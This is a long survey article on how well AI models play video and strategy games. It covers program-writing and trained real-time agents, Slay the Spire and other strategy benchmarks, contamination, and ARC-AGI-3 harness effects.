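A model can avoid replying during the game by writing a program beforehand to play it. The winner of the PokéAgent competition started this way, then improved the result with reinforcement learning. PlayScriptBench, introduced in November 2026 in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, tests the programs alone on 16 browser games, including Flappy Bird, Tetris and Pac-Man. The game pauses while the model writes, and the finished program then plays at full speed without calling the model again.

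The model works in four stages. It first explores the game and summarises how the game behaves. It then writes a function that takes a frame and returns facts such as the player's position. Next, it writes code that turns these facts into answers a strategy can use, such as whether it is safe to jump. Finally, it writes the strategy itself.

The main scores test only part of this process, because the researchers gave each strategy a correct reading of the screen so that poor perception would not hide good planning. In each game, they set the lowest average score among the 13 models to 0 and the highest to 1. A high score therefore means a program did well compared with the other models' programs, which may all have played badly. In Flappy Bird, where the player gets a point for each gap the bird passes through, no program averaged more than one point.

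When the programs had to read the screen themselves, they almost stopped working.

| Model | Strategy score, correct reading supplied | Strategy score, model's own code for reading the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.600 | 0.052 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.255 | 0.013 |

Small errors can ruin a program because nobody corrects them during play. In Knife Hit, one model's perception code was 74% accurate, but the code built on top of it was only 3% accurate. A model that receives each new frame can at least detect that its last action failed.

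Writing a program to play the game takes far fewer model calls and tokens than having the model play directly. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, writing one took five model calls per game and about 27,000 tokens. Having the same model look at the game every tenth of a second took 214 calls and about 2.3 million tokens for one run. The program can play again without more model calls, so ten runs still needed only five calls, compared with 2,141 when the model played directly.

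In this comparison, the program scored 0.600 and the model playing directly scored 0.357, but only the program received a correct reading of the screen. When the program used its own perception code, it scored 0.052. These results therefore support using programs to save time and money, but they do not yet show that programs play better from the screen alone.

The method is better suited to games with a limited range of situations, where a fixed strategy can work, and PlayScriptBench uses such games by design. A long role-playing game keeps introducing new places, rules and goals, so the model would have to revise its program during the game. Several of the models tested, such as GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, were small versions, so the scores do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

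### Training a model to play at game speed

The other way to get around latency is to train a model to produce controls directly, usually with little or no written reasoning. By contrast, Cradle, an agent from 2024, used a general model without training it to play. It reasoned at every step and controlled games through the keyboard and mouse. According to *Lumine*, Cradle completed missions in Red Dead Redemption 2 that take people about an hour, but it could not play in real time.

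Lumine can keep up with a game that does not wait for it. It is built on an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading general models. ByteDance trained it on 1,731 hours of people playing Genshin Impact, a large 3D role-playing game, then on 200 hours of play with written instructions and 15 hours with written reasoning.

Lumine receives a new frame five times a second and produces controls for the next 200 milliseconds. Each set of controls contains one mouse movement and six groups of key presses, with each group lasting 33 milliseconds. One set might turn the camera towards a treasure chest, run forward for most of the interval and then press the key that opens it. Lumine writes its reasoning only when it needs a new plan, for example after finishing a task. This design and other optimisations cut latency by a factor of about 25.

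*Game-TARS* (2025), also from ByteDance, describes an agent trained on a much wider range of games. The training data included about 20,000 hours of play and more than 500 games, as well as ordinary images, text and examples of programming and computer use. The agent acts every 50 to 100 milliseconds.

At that speed, a model trained to copy a human player can learn just to repeat the previous action. A person running through a field may hold the same key for several seconds, so more than 90% of the recorded actions are repeats, and a model can predict most of them correctly by never changing what it does. Game-TARS therefore gives repeated actions less weight in training. The first in a run of identical actions counts fully, the second half, the third a quarter, and so on.

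This change lowered the model's overall accuracy at predicting recorded actions from 59% to 47%, but raised its accuracy on steps that did not repeat the previous action from 12% to 39%. Its success rate in Minecraft fights also rose, from 14.5% to 22.2%. The first model's overall accuracy had overstated its ability because repeated actions were easy to predict.

*Game-TARS* also tested when written reasoning is worth the delay.

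| When the model reasons | Minecraft success rate | Doom reward | 2048 score | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 445 | 22 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 986 | 68 |
| At selected steps | 63% | 11.5 | 924 | 37 |

Reasoning at every step more than doubled the score in the puzzle game 2048 but nearly halved the reward in Doom. The researchers attribute the drop to both latency and false conclusions in the reasoning, such as that the agent had already reached its goal. Reasoning only at selected steps was a good compromise, although the agent still did best in Doom with no reasoning at all.

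Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. Its training data came mainly from people playing seven commercial games and three research environments. In some sessions, one person gave instructions while another played, so the recordings paired instructions with the actions that followed. DeepMind added dialogue and reasoning written by a larger Gemini model, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

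*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trains a game-playing model on ordinary internet videos in which players show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with each pressed button lit up. The researchers trained a program to read these pictures and used it to label 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. The program identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames, so paid players did not have to record everything again. The researchers hid the gamepad from the playing model so that it could not just copy the buttons.

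NitroGen produces 16 gamepad actions from a single frame, but it cannot follow written instructions or plan far ahead. Magne and colleagues freeze the game while the model generates its actions and leave real-time play to future work. Producing controls directly is therefore not enough to show that a model can keep up with a running game.

The same caution applies to *Game-TARS*'s tests on unfamiliar browser games, where the researchers paused the games because of the model's latency.

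| Agent | Training on games | Actions | Games outside the training data | Longest task reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cradle (2024) | None | Reasoning at every step, not in real time | No game training to compare with | Missions that take people about an hour |
| SIMA 2 (2025) | Human play in ten games and research environments, then reinforcement learning | Several keyboard and mouse actions per reply | Completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories | Up to an hour in ASKA, after practice there and with human instructions |
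| Game-TARS (2025) | About 20,000 hours, more than 500 games | 10 to 20 a second, with browser games paused | Near or above the level of new human players in most of four browser games | Minecraft tasks of up to 600 steps |
| Lumine (2025) | 1,731 hours of one game | 30 a second, in real time | Finished a 100-minute mission in one game and a five-hour chapter in another | Story missions that take people about five hours |
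| NitroGen (2026) | 40,000 hours, more than 1,000 games | 16 gamepad actions per reply, with the game paused | Up to 52% higher success than a model trained from scratch, after further training on the new game | Tasks of a few minutes |

Lumine's five-hour missions are by far the longest, but they are easier to plan than five hours of an open-ended game because Genshin Impact explains new features on the screen and its story supplies the next goal. The training recordings also covered the whole opening storyline that Lumine later completed. Lumine's results in Wuthering Waves and Honkai: Star Rail are better evidence of general skill, although both are role-playing games that share many of Genshin Impact's conventions, and Honkai: Star Rail has the same developer.

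The Game-TARS result compares the model's best score from at least five runs with the best score among at least four people who had never played the games. Scores in three of the four games cover only a short stretch of play, such as 20 seconds or the time to a first checkpoint. A short test can show good reactions, but a model could do well on it without remembering or planning anything.

*SIMA 2* makes a rough comparison between its agent and beginners. On their first attempts, people new to the games succeeded in about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game. *SIMA 2* describes the agent's initial performance as approaching theirs. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted only people's first attempts, because people learned the controls and the map within two or three tasks.

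All of these agents still give up some memory for speed. SIMA 2 uses a short context window to keep latency low, and it still has trouble with very long tasks. Lumine keeps at most its 20 most recent steps, which cover four seconds of play, and relies on its written reasoning for anything older. Game-TARS similarly discards old pictures but keeps its written thoughts from more than 2,000 steps. Once a picture is discarded, the agent has no memory of any object in it that it never wrote about.

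### Does a trained player still test a general model?

Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2% of SIMA 2's automatically scored tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. After training, Flash-Lite came close to experienced human players on average. Most of that performance must therefore come from the training, so it would be misleading to credit it to the Gemini model that people use for other work.

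DeepMind concludes that training on text and images alone does not produce skilled control. Its results support this for the 2025 Gemini models, although some tasks lasted only a few seconds, so slow replies may have contributed to the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol later succeeded on *GameWorld*'s browser games, which suggests that a newer general model with a good harness can do much better, at least when the game pauses for its replies.

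The training also made SIMA 2 worse at other tasks. Compared with the original Flash-Lite model, its scores fell by 8.4% on a programming test, 15.4% on a mathematics test and 19.5% on a science test. *SIMA 2* calls such losses modest. The agent can still converse and follow instructions in languages that were not in its game training, so it has kept much of its general ability. But the drop in science is noticeable for anyone who wants one model to do everything.

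These agents are still more general than specialists such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. SIMA 2, Game-TARS and NitroGen each use the same parameters across many games, and Lumine could play two new games without further training. They are best for testing whether skills learned in some games carry over to others. To test this, researchers need to keep whole games, not just particular levels, out of the training data, as Magne and colleagues did.

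This transfer can be uneven. NitroGen's earlier training helped most with tasks that many games have in common. The researchers trained it without one 3D role-playing game, then trained it further on 30 hours of play from that game. Its success rate was 52% higher in combat than that of a new model trained on the same 30 hours, and 25% higher in navigation, but only 5% higher in tasks peculiar to that game. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 30% would count as 50%.

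A general model can also direct a trained player. In one version of SIMA 2, Gemini Pro periodically reviews the recent video, writes a summary for its own later use and sends an instruction in ordinary language. SIMA 2 controls the keyboard and mouse in the meantime. Together they built a campfire from a diagram, which required working out the steps and tracking which ones were finished. Researchers could test planning in a running game by keeping the same player and changing only the model that directs it. The planner would not have to react within a fraction of a second. *SIMA 2* gives examples of this setup but does not compare different directing models.

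## How well do models plan and manage resources over a whole strategy game?

In a turn-based strategy game, a slow reply doesn't hurt the player, and most of the facts a player needs appear on the screen as words and numbers. A model that loses is therefore more likely to have planned badly than to have reacted too late. Slay the Spire suits such a test because every choice is discrete and a run ends in a clear win or loss. Cheng and colleagues chose its sequel for their memory experiments partly because the rules can be written as text. A public database from May 2026 lists 576 cards, 293 relics, 115 monsters and 66 events.

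### How Slay the Spire works

The player climbs through three acts, each a branching map of rooms that ends in a boss fight. In a fight, the player normally draws five cards a turn and has enough energy to play about three of them. Some cards deal damage, others block it, and a few have effects that last for the rest of the fight. Enemies show what they will do next, so the player can decide whether to attack or defend. Health lost in one fight stays lost in the next, and a player who runs out has to start again from the beginning, as in NetHack.

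Between fights, the player manages several resources. After most fights, the game offers a few new cards, and the player may take one or none. Shops sell cards and can also remove unwanted ones. At a rest site, the player either recovers health or permanently improves a card. Elite enemies are dangerous, but beating one earns a relic, an item with a permanent effect, so it can be worth losing some health to fight them.

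In the sequel, a full run covers about 50 floors. *AlphaDefect*, which describes a specialist agent for that game, reports that a run with one of the characters takes about 800 decisions, about 85% of them in fights. The remaining 120 or so determine which cards the player has in all later fights.

Luck can also make a good player lose or a poor one win, because the player cannot see the order of the cards in the draw pile or what the next rewards will be. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone played.

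Both games have difficulty levels called Ascensions, each of which adds a handicap to those from the levels below. The original has 20 and the sequel 10, and at the highest level of each, the third act ends with two boss fights in a row. The original also has an optional final opponent, the Heart. To reach it, the player must collect three keys during the run, each of which comes with a drawback, such as giving up a relic or a chance to rest. Beating the Heart at Ascension 20 is the usual standard for expert play.

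### SpireClimb

Chen's *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (2026) introduced Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark in October 2026. General models play the real games through a computer-use harness, so they have to click on the right things as well as make good decisions. They play for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the results in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Game and difficulty | Model | Runs won | Top human players (estimate) |
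|---|---|---|---|
| Original, easiest | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | — |
| Original, hardest | GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 85% |
| Original, hardest | GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 85% |
| Sequel, hardest | GPT-6 Astra | 35% | About 95% |

Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win even at the easiest level. At the hardest level of the original, all the other models tested still win almost none of their runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over GPT-6 Astra there is weak evidence of a real difference. If the true win rates were 20% and 17%, a test would need about 2,600 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

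In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, a hobby project from spring 2026, a developer spent $100 on having Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 play the sequel soon after its release in March. The harness gave the models the complete state of the game as text and let them keep notes. In four games with a new character, the Necrobinder, they never beat the first boss. Opus did better with the Ironclad, a character from the original game, and reached the boss of the second act. That boss starts a countdown, which the player can delay by a turn by spending one energy. Opus did not know what would happen at zero, so it decided to wait and save its energy, even though it noted that unused energy does not carry over, and it died in four turns.

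Specialist agents, like language models, do much worse at the hardest levels than at the easiest. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, trained such agents for the sequel and measured their win rates at five levels.

| Ascension level in the sequel | Ironclad | Average of five characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 80.2% |
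| 4 | 88.3% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 72.3% | 51.8% |
| 9 | 39.3% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 15.6% | 8.1% |

Most of the fall comes in the last two steps, and level 10 adds the second final boss. An agent that wins nine runs in ten at the easiest level may therefore still be far from expert play, since a player there can survive many wasteful choices that would be fatal at harder levels.

### Can the sequel's result be checked?

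Chen and Xie also tested GPT-6 Astra on the sequel at Ascension 10, the level at which it has a 35% win rate on SpireClimb. Through a text interface and with maximum reasoning, it won none of 11 games. In a setup closer to SpireClimb's, with screenshots and access to the game's wiki, it won none of eight games playing a character called the Defect. If its chance of winning each game were 35%, it would lose 11 in a row about 0.9% of the time and eight in a row about 3% of the time.

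Bad luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. The choice of character could account for some of the difference, since Chen and Xie's own agents won 15.6% of their games with the Ironclad but only 1.6% with the Necrobinder. The wiki may also have helped. Chen and Xie point out that Epoch AI's published data do not link to logs of individual runs, so outsiders cannot check them, but they did not record the seeds or screenshots of their own eight games. Their tests were also too small to show that the model cannot win. With a true win rate of 10%, it would still lose all 19 games about 14% of the time.

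*AlphaDefect* reports that human players of all skill levels won 11% to 20% of their uploaded runs at Ascension 10, depending on the character and the version of the game. A model that won 35% would be better than a typical player in this group. The group is probably stronger than the average buyer of the game, since its members play at the highest difficulty and upload their results.

The original game is almost a decade old, and people have written a lot about it. Epoch AI added the sequel partly to check whether the models were relying on that writing. GPT-6 Astra's higher win rate in the sequel suggests that they were not relying on it entirely, although many cards and rules carry over and the sequel's hardest level is easier. Epoch AI addresses the same concern in EBR-bench by using a lesser-known game.

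### Amber Eye and other specialists

*Amber Eye*, by the developer 8e9f, describes a specialist agent for the original game. In a sample of 100 games at the hardest level, Amber Eye won 90, including 19 in a row. Its neural network began with almost no knowledge of the game and learned by playing about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. A person would need almost 1,600 years to play that many games at an hour each.

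Amber Eye had to beat the Heart at Ascension 20 to win, and *AlphaDefect* reports that SpireClimb's 20% uses the same condition. However, Amber Eye plays only the Ironclad, so its 90% is directly comparable to a model's results only if the model also played the Ironclad. Amber Eye's true win rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%, so it is not clear that it plays better than the best human players.

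Much of the gap between 20% and 90% comes from preparation and help. Amber Eye receives the game state directly from a mod, while a model in SpireClimb has to operate the game through its interface. Amber Eye can also use a simulator to examine about 262,000 possible positions before each move. This search isn't cheating, because Amber Eye does not know the hidden order of the cards, but a general model has no such simulator unless someone gives it one or it writes its own.

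The best specialist for the sequel so far is *AlphaDefect*, which has a separate network for each of six characters. Each network was trained on between 1.3 and 6.7 billion decisions. The next table compares *AlphaDefect* with the other agents at the sequel's hardest level.

| Player | Game version | Input | Runs won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in SpireClimb | 0.107.1 | Screenshots and the game's wiki | 35% |
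| GPT-6 Astra in Chen and Xie's test | 0.107.1 | Text | 0 of 11 |
| Chen and Xie's agents | 0.107.1 | Exact game state | 8% on average |
| Spire Mentor, which searches thousands of positions per combat decision | 0.107.1 | Exact game state | 9% in Chen and Xie's test, 14% reported by its author |
| *AlphaDefect*, without search | 0.111.0 and 0.113.1 | Exact game state and calculated consequences | 62% to 77% |
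| *AlphaDefect*, with search in the hardest fights | The same | The same | 68% to 80% |

If SpireClimb's figure is right, a general model was ahead of the published specialists on version 0.107.1, even though they had trained on the sequel for a billion decisions and it had not. *AlphaDefect* overtook it by a wide margin on later versions. The two results for Spire Mentor show how much small rule differences can matter. According to Chen and Xie, the version its author used still gave the player rewards between the two final bosses.

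The software calculated how much damage each card would do and how much health the player would lose by ending the turn, and included these figures in *AlphaDefect*'s input. To see how much they helped, the researchers took the Ironclad's network partway through its training and continued the training with and without them. The network without the figures won 49.0% of 1,000 test runs, compared with 57.3% for the network with them. When the researchers instead removed the information that identifies each card, relic and enemy, the network won no runs.

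The resulting skill is also narrow. The network trained for one character, the Fool, won none of 192 runs as the Necrobinder. The Defect's network could cope with some change, since it kept its win rate after the publisher updated the game, once the researchers had added the new content to its input. A general model does not need separate training for each character, but it may still play some characters much worse than others, as the Claude models did.

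### A card that helps now and hurts later

Taking a new card usually makes the next few fights easier. But it also makes the deck larger, so the best cards come up less often. This matters most at the end, because the final bosses have a lot of health and the player needs damage that grows during the fight.

Suppose a deck contains one key card that adds 10 damage the turn after the player plays it, 20 the turn after that, and 10 more each turn from then on. The player draws five cards a turn, and the final fight lasts eight turns. If the player draws and plays the key card on the first turn, it adds 10 + 20 + … + 70 = 280 damage. If the player draws and plays it on the fifth turn, it adds only 60.

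| Cards in the deck | Chance of drawing the key card within two turns | Turns needed to see every card | Average damage the key card adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 67% | 3 | 213 |
| 16 | 63% | 4 | 206 |
| 20 | 50% | 4 | 185 |
| 25 | 40% | 5 | 160 |

Early in the run, the player is offered an attack card that deals 10 damage. The basic attack in the starting deck deals 6, so adding the new card may end the next fight a turn sooner and save some health. But 40 floors later, the larger deck does about 7 less damage to the final boss, assuming the new card is no better by then than the rest of the deck. The loss is so small that no single choice like this looks like a mistake, but a player who makes it ten times loses 53 damage, a quarter of what the key card would have added.

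In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, the models repeatedly turned down new cards after fights to keep the deck small. This is sensible late in a run, but the starting cards are weak, and a player who adds nothing to them in the first act soon dies. Players discuss small decks at length online, so the models had probably learned to keep the deck small without learning when to do so.

A good player has to judge how strong the deck is now and what the next few rooms and the final boss will require. Whether a card is worth taking can change within a few floors. A model could correctly explain the value of a small deck and still apply the idea at the wrong time, like the models that knowingly ate rotten food in NetHack.

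The models in that project also had trouble with a much simpler task, declining a card reward. After declining, they returned to a list of rewards that still included it. They mistook it for a new one, opened it, saw the same three cards and declined them again. They did this at every card reward for entire runs, and neither model wrote a note that would have prevented it.

### Do runs fail in the planning or in the last fight?

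Models can also lose a run by playing too cautiously. Fujiwara (2026), in the Japanese news article *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, reports on a study in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 played the original *Slay the Spire* at its hardest level. According to the article, the models struggled in the second half of the run and died because they put safety first. This is plausible given the game's rules, since a player who avoids elite enemies and always rests instead of improving a card has more health for the next room but reaches the last boss with few relics and a weak deck.

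*AlphaDefect* reports results from SpireBench, a benchmark that tested 20 language models at the same level. The best models matched the average human player but remained far behind experts.

The specialists also lose mostly late in the game. Without search, *AlphaDefect* suffers 47% to 68% of its losses at the two final bosses, depending on the character. At the easiest level, which has only one final boss, an early version of one of Chen and Xie's agents made only 7% of its decisions in the final boss fight but suffered 59% of its losses there. A learning agent therefore gets little practice at the part of the game where it fails most.

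Chen and Xie note that a deck assembled badly in the first act can make the last fights impossible to win. *AlphaDefect* tested how often this was the problem by replaying the end of 241 runs that the Defect's network had lost to the final bosses. Each run was restarted just before the first of the two fights, and both were played again from the same position, with the cards coming up in a new random order.

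| Player, starting from 241 positions that had led to a loss | Positions won |
|---|---|
| The same network | 98 (41%) |
| The same network with search | 112 (46%) |
| A program that knew all the random outcomes in advance | 191 (79%) |

At least 79% of the decks could therefore win under some order of cards, and the network itself won with 41% of the decks when it got a different order. These runs were not already lost when the final fights began, and some failed because the order was unlucky. The gap between 41% and 79% is harder to interpret because the program could prepare for cards that no real player could have foreseen. Better play without that foreknowledge might close much of the gap or very little of it.

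The researchers also tried five ways to improve the network's deck-building, such as rewarding it for a valuable deck and pushing it towards known types of deck. None of them raised the win rate, and forcing it into one type of deck lowered the win rate by 6 to 12 percentage points. Weak decks do not seem to be this agent's main remaining problem.

The same may not be true of general models. *AlphaDefect* reached the first of the final bosses in about 93% of its runs with the Defect, so its decks were good enough for nearly everything before that. A model that dies on the way there, or arrives with a deck of untouched starting cards, has a different problem. Researchers could run the same experiment on a general model's losses by having a strong specialist take over just before the final fights. If the specialist usually won, the model's deck was good enough and it lost because of how it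 played the fights. If the specialist usually lost too, the model probably went wrong much earlier.

### Saving and spending in Balatro

Balatro is another single-player card game with random rewards, but money plays a larger role. The player scores points by making poker hands and must reach a target in each round to continue, and the targets rise quickly. Between rounds, the player can spend money on jokers, special cards that add to or multiply the score, and needs a good combination of them to keep up.

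Unspent money earns $1 of interest for every $5, up to $5 a round. A player with $25 who buys a joker for $6 has $19 left and collects $3 in interest instead of $5. The joker is worth buying if it prevents a loss soon or if its effect on later rounds is worth more than the lost interest. As in Slay the Spire, saving too much can end the run early, while spending on small improvements can leave the player unable to afford a much better one later.

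A full run of Balatro has eight stages, called antes, of three rounds each. *AlphaDefect* cites a specialist agent from 2026 that used separate networks for playing hands and for shopping, and that reached only the third ante on average, even after training in a fast copy of the game. BalatroBench tests language models on the same game. The player chooses from a short list of cards and purchases, so reflexes don't affect the result.

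### Building a factory in Factorio

Factorio requires the player to design something, whereas the card games offer a few options at a time. The player digs up ore and builds machines that gradually take over the work, from mining to assembling complicated parts. One product feeds into the next, so the chain of dependent goals can become very long.

The Factorio Learning Environment (2025) has models build factories by writing Python code. The model sends a program that places machines or moves items, then reads the printed results and error messages before writing the next one. It does not have to control a character in real time or interpret images. In one part of the benchmark, the model gets fixed tasks with limited resources, such as building a production line for a particular item. In the other, it starts on an empty map, and its only goal is to build the largest factory it can.

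An electronic circuit is an early product in the game, but making it already requires coordinating several parts of a factory. Each circuit takes one iron plate and three lengths of copper cable, and one copper plate makes two lengths of cable. To make 60 circuits a minute, a factory needs 60 iron plates and 90 copper plates a minute. If the model plans for 60 of each, the factory runs short of copper and makes only 40 circuits a minute while iron piles up. The model also has to fit drills, furnaces, conveyor belts, robotic arms and power lines around one another.

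The models of early 2025 managed the first part of this chain. On the open map, some discovered that electric drills would make the factory grow faster, which meant building a power supply before it brought any benefit. They did not automate products like electronic circuits. Poor spatial reasoning was a common reason, and the models were also bad at working out why a factory had stopped. They could write a program for a small step, but a misplaced machine could stop everything that depended on it.

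An unnoticed mistake, such as an unconnected belt, also becomes harder to find with each machine the model adds. But the results predate the models that now win at Slay the Spire, so they don't show whether current models still fail at the same point.

### Running an empire in Civilization

In Civilization and similar games, the player founds cities, researches technology, trades and fights over hundreds of turns. All the cities draw on the same limited resources. Sending out a settler on turn 20 slows the first city but may lead to a second one whose income pays for an army on turn 150. The player also has to choose which of several ways to win to pursue.

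CivRealm (2024) is built on Freeciv, an open-source game inspired by Civilization, and presents the game to agents as either numbers or text. It includes short practice games that each cover one part of play, such as fighting a battle or developing a city. A standard reinforcement-learning agent did reasonably well in these, but neither reinforcement-learning agents nor language-model agents made substantial progress in the full game. As with the tasks in *GameBoyWorlds*, doing well at separate parts of a game did not mean an agent could combine them.

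In Vox Deorum (2025), a language model set the overall strategy in Civilization V, while the game's existing computer player moved the units and managed the details. With this help, two open models could play complete games and compete with the ordinary computer players. The result is evidence that a language model can choose a sensible strategy, but we learn much less from it about whether the model could carry out that strategy itself, because conventional software made most of the moves.

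CivBench (2026) has language models play Civilization VI through tools. A tool can return the exact state of a city, so a model does not have to read it from a crowded map. The model still has to choose which cities to check, and it may miss a threat on a distant border if it never checks that area.

### From wood to diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft players have to make tools in a particular order. They need wood to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine the stone for a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, but players also need a furnace and fuel to smelt the ore before they can make the iron pickaxe required to mine diamonds. A player who uses the last wood on something else, or goes deep underground without a crafting table, has to go back for more wood.

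MineDojo (2022) built a test of more than 3,000 tasks in Minecraft and collected a large library of videos, wiki pages and forum posts for agents to learn from. A year later, Voyager used GPT-4 to explore the game without a fixed goal. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to what the agent already had, wrote a JavaScript program to carry it out and revised the program if it failed. Voyager saved working programs to a library so that later programs could use them. The agent stored everything it learned in this library and a record of completed tasks.

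Voyager made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three of its runs and a diamond tool in one of them. When the researchers replaced the task order GPT-4 chose with a random one, the agent found 93% fewer kinds of items. Some of GPT-4's plans failed because they were impossible, such as making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game at the time, or burning cobblestone as fuel.

Voyager had a lot of help with everything except planning. It received the game state as text, and a software library handled much of the movement and mining. Its diamond tool therefore shows that GPT-4 could follow a chain of about ten dependent goals when most of them took only a few function calls, but not that it could have found and mined the diamonds from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse.

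In the newer Minecraft tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 20 tasks, each with two to six subtasks. This result can't be compared directly with Voyager's seemingly longer chain, because Voyager chose its own goals and could drop one that proved too hard, while GPT-6 Astra had to complete every subtask it was given. An agent that can change its goals can make steady progress without showing that it can finish a particular plan.

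## Can a model learn a game it does not already know?

Most of the games in these tests are famous, so a model's training data probably includes guides to them. When training data reveals parts of a test in this way, it is called contamination. If a model finishes one of these games, its score doesn't show how much it worked out and how much it remembered.

The Pokémon runs suggest that recall helps more with the overall route than with individual puzzles. In an unknown game, a model has to work out both.

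### Keeping recall out of the test

| Approach | Example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the game secret | Three of VideoGameBench's ten games | The company that runs a model receives the game's frames during testing |
| Choose an obscure game | Earthborne Rangers, a board game | Developers may train later models on it |
| Choose a game newer than the training data | Slay the Spire 2 | A sequel shares many cards and rules with the original |
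| Alter a known game | Ace Attorney with hidden names and rephrased text | Researchers can rarely change a commercial game's rules or levels |
| Build a new game | ARC-AGI-3 | Developers can build similar games and train on them |

A new game stops being unknown once a later model's training data includes it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's training data ended, but advice about the original Slay the Spire could still have helped.

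Keeping test tasks secret has a similar limit. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, reports top scores only on unpublished tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still generate thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them. That may be a legitimate way to teach a general skill, but it makes the hidden tasks more familiar to the model.

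A researcher could measure how much recall helps by having the same model play a famous game and a disguised copy with the same rules but different names, pictures and solutions. People who knew neither version would also have to play both, to check that the disguise had not made the game harder. qingze's comparison of FireRed and Crystal came close to this, but those games have different maps. With Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI added knowledge instead of removing it, by giving models advice they probably lacked and measuring how much their scores rose.

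Even when a model has no prior knowledge of a game, "learning" it can mean several things. Suppose a player steps on a red tile and dies. Concluding that red tiles are deadly is inferring a rule. Using that rule to get through later levels faster is improving within a run. Using notes from that run to do better in a new one is improving across runs. A model may be good at one of these and bad at another, and each of the main benchmarks tests a different mix.

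### ARC-AGI-3: working out the rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based grid games without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and new rules can appear as the game goes on. In one maze game, for example, the player first has to deal with the layout, then with guards, and then with moving patrols.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. The human baseline, *h*, is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. An agent that needs *a* actions earns (*h*/*a*)² of the credit. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 25 earns 64% and one that takes 200 earns 1%. An agent that tries everything until something works therefore gets almost no credit, even if it finishes every level.

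ARC Prize counts actions because they show how much experience of a game the agent needed. Thinking time does not count, so an agent can reason for any length of time before each action.

A score of 100% against the human baseline is also far above ordinary human performance. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and although some people solved each game, many failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that nine of the 13 people who tried the maze game finished it, but only two of 12 finished another game. The median for each level excludes people who failed it. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%.

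According to R&D World, every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The later scores below come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't list the harness or the reasoning effort (how much a model is set to think before it acts). Other ARC Prize pages list them for some models.

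| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness and reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard; effort not stated |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Harness not stated; high effort |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard; maximum effort |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | Provider Adapter; high effort |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
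| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model save notes from one action to the next but discards its private reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own context management system, which keeps that reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's September entry for GPT-6 matches the model's best score with the adapter, so the November scores near 100% probably also come from an adapter.

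ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at every effort level in both harnesses, and the results show why the figures reported for the model differ so much.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made little difference to the model's performance with the adapter but a large difference in the Standard harness, although there the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The Standard run with no reasoning cost $49,791, nearly twice as much as the one at maximum effort.

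TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. That is still a very large improvement, and it can't be due to the harness, which was the same for both models.

### Remembering what the last level taught

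The effect of the harness is also evidence about learning. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July and found that the model had to work out the game again at every action. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output.

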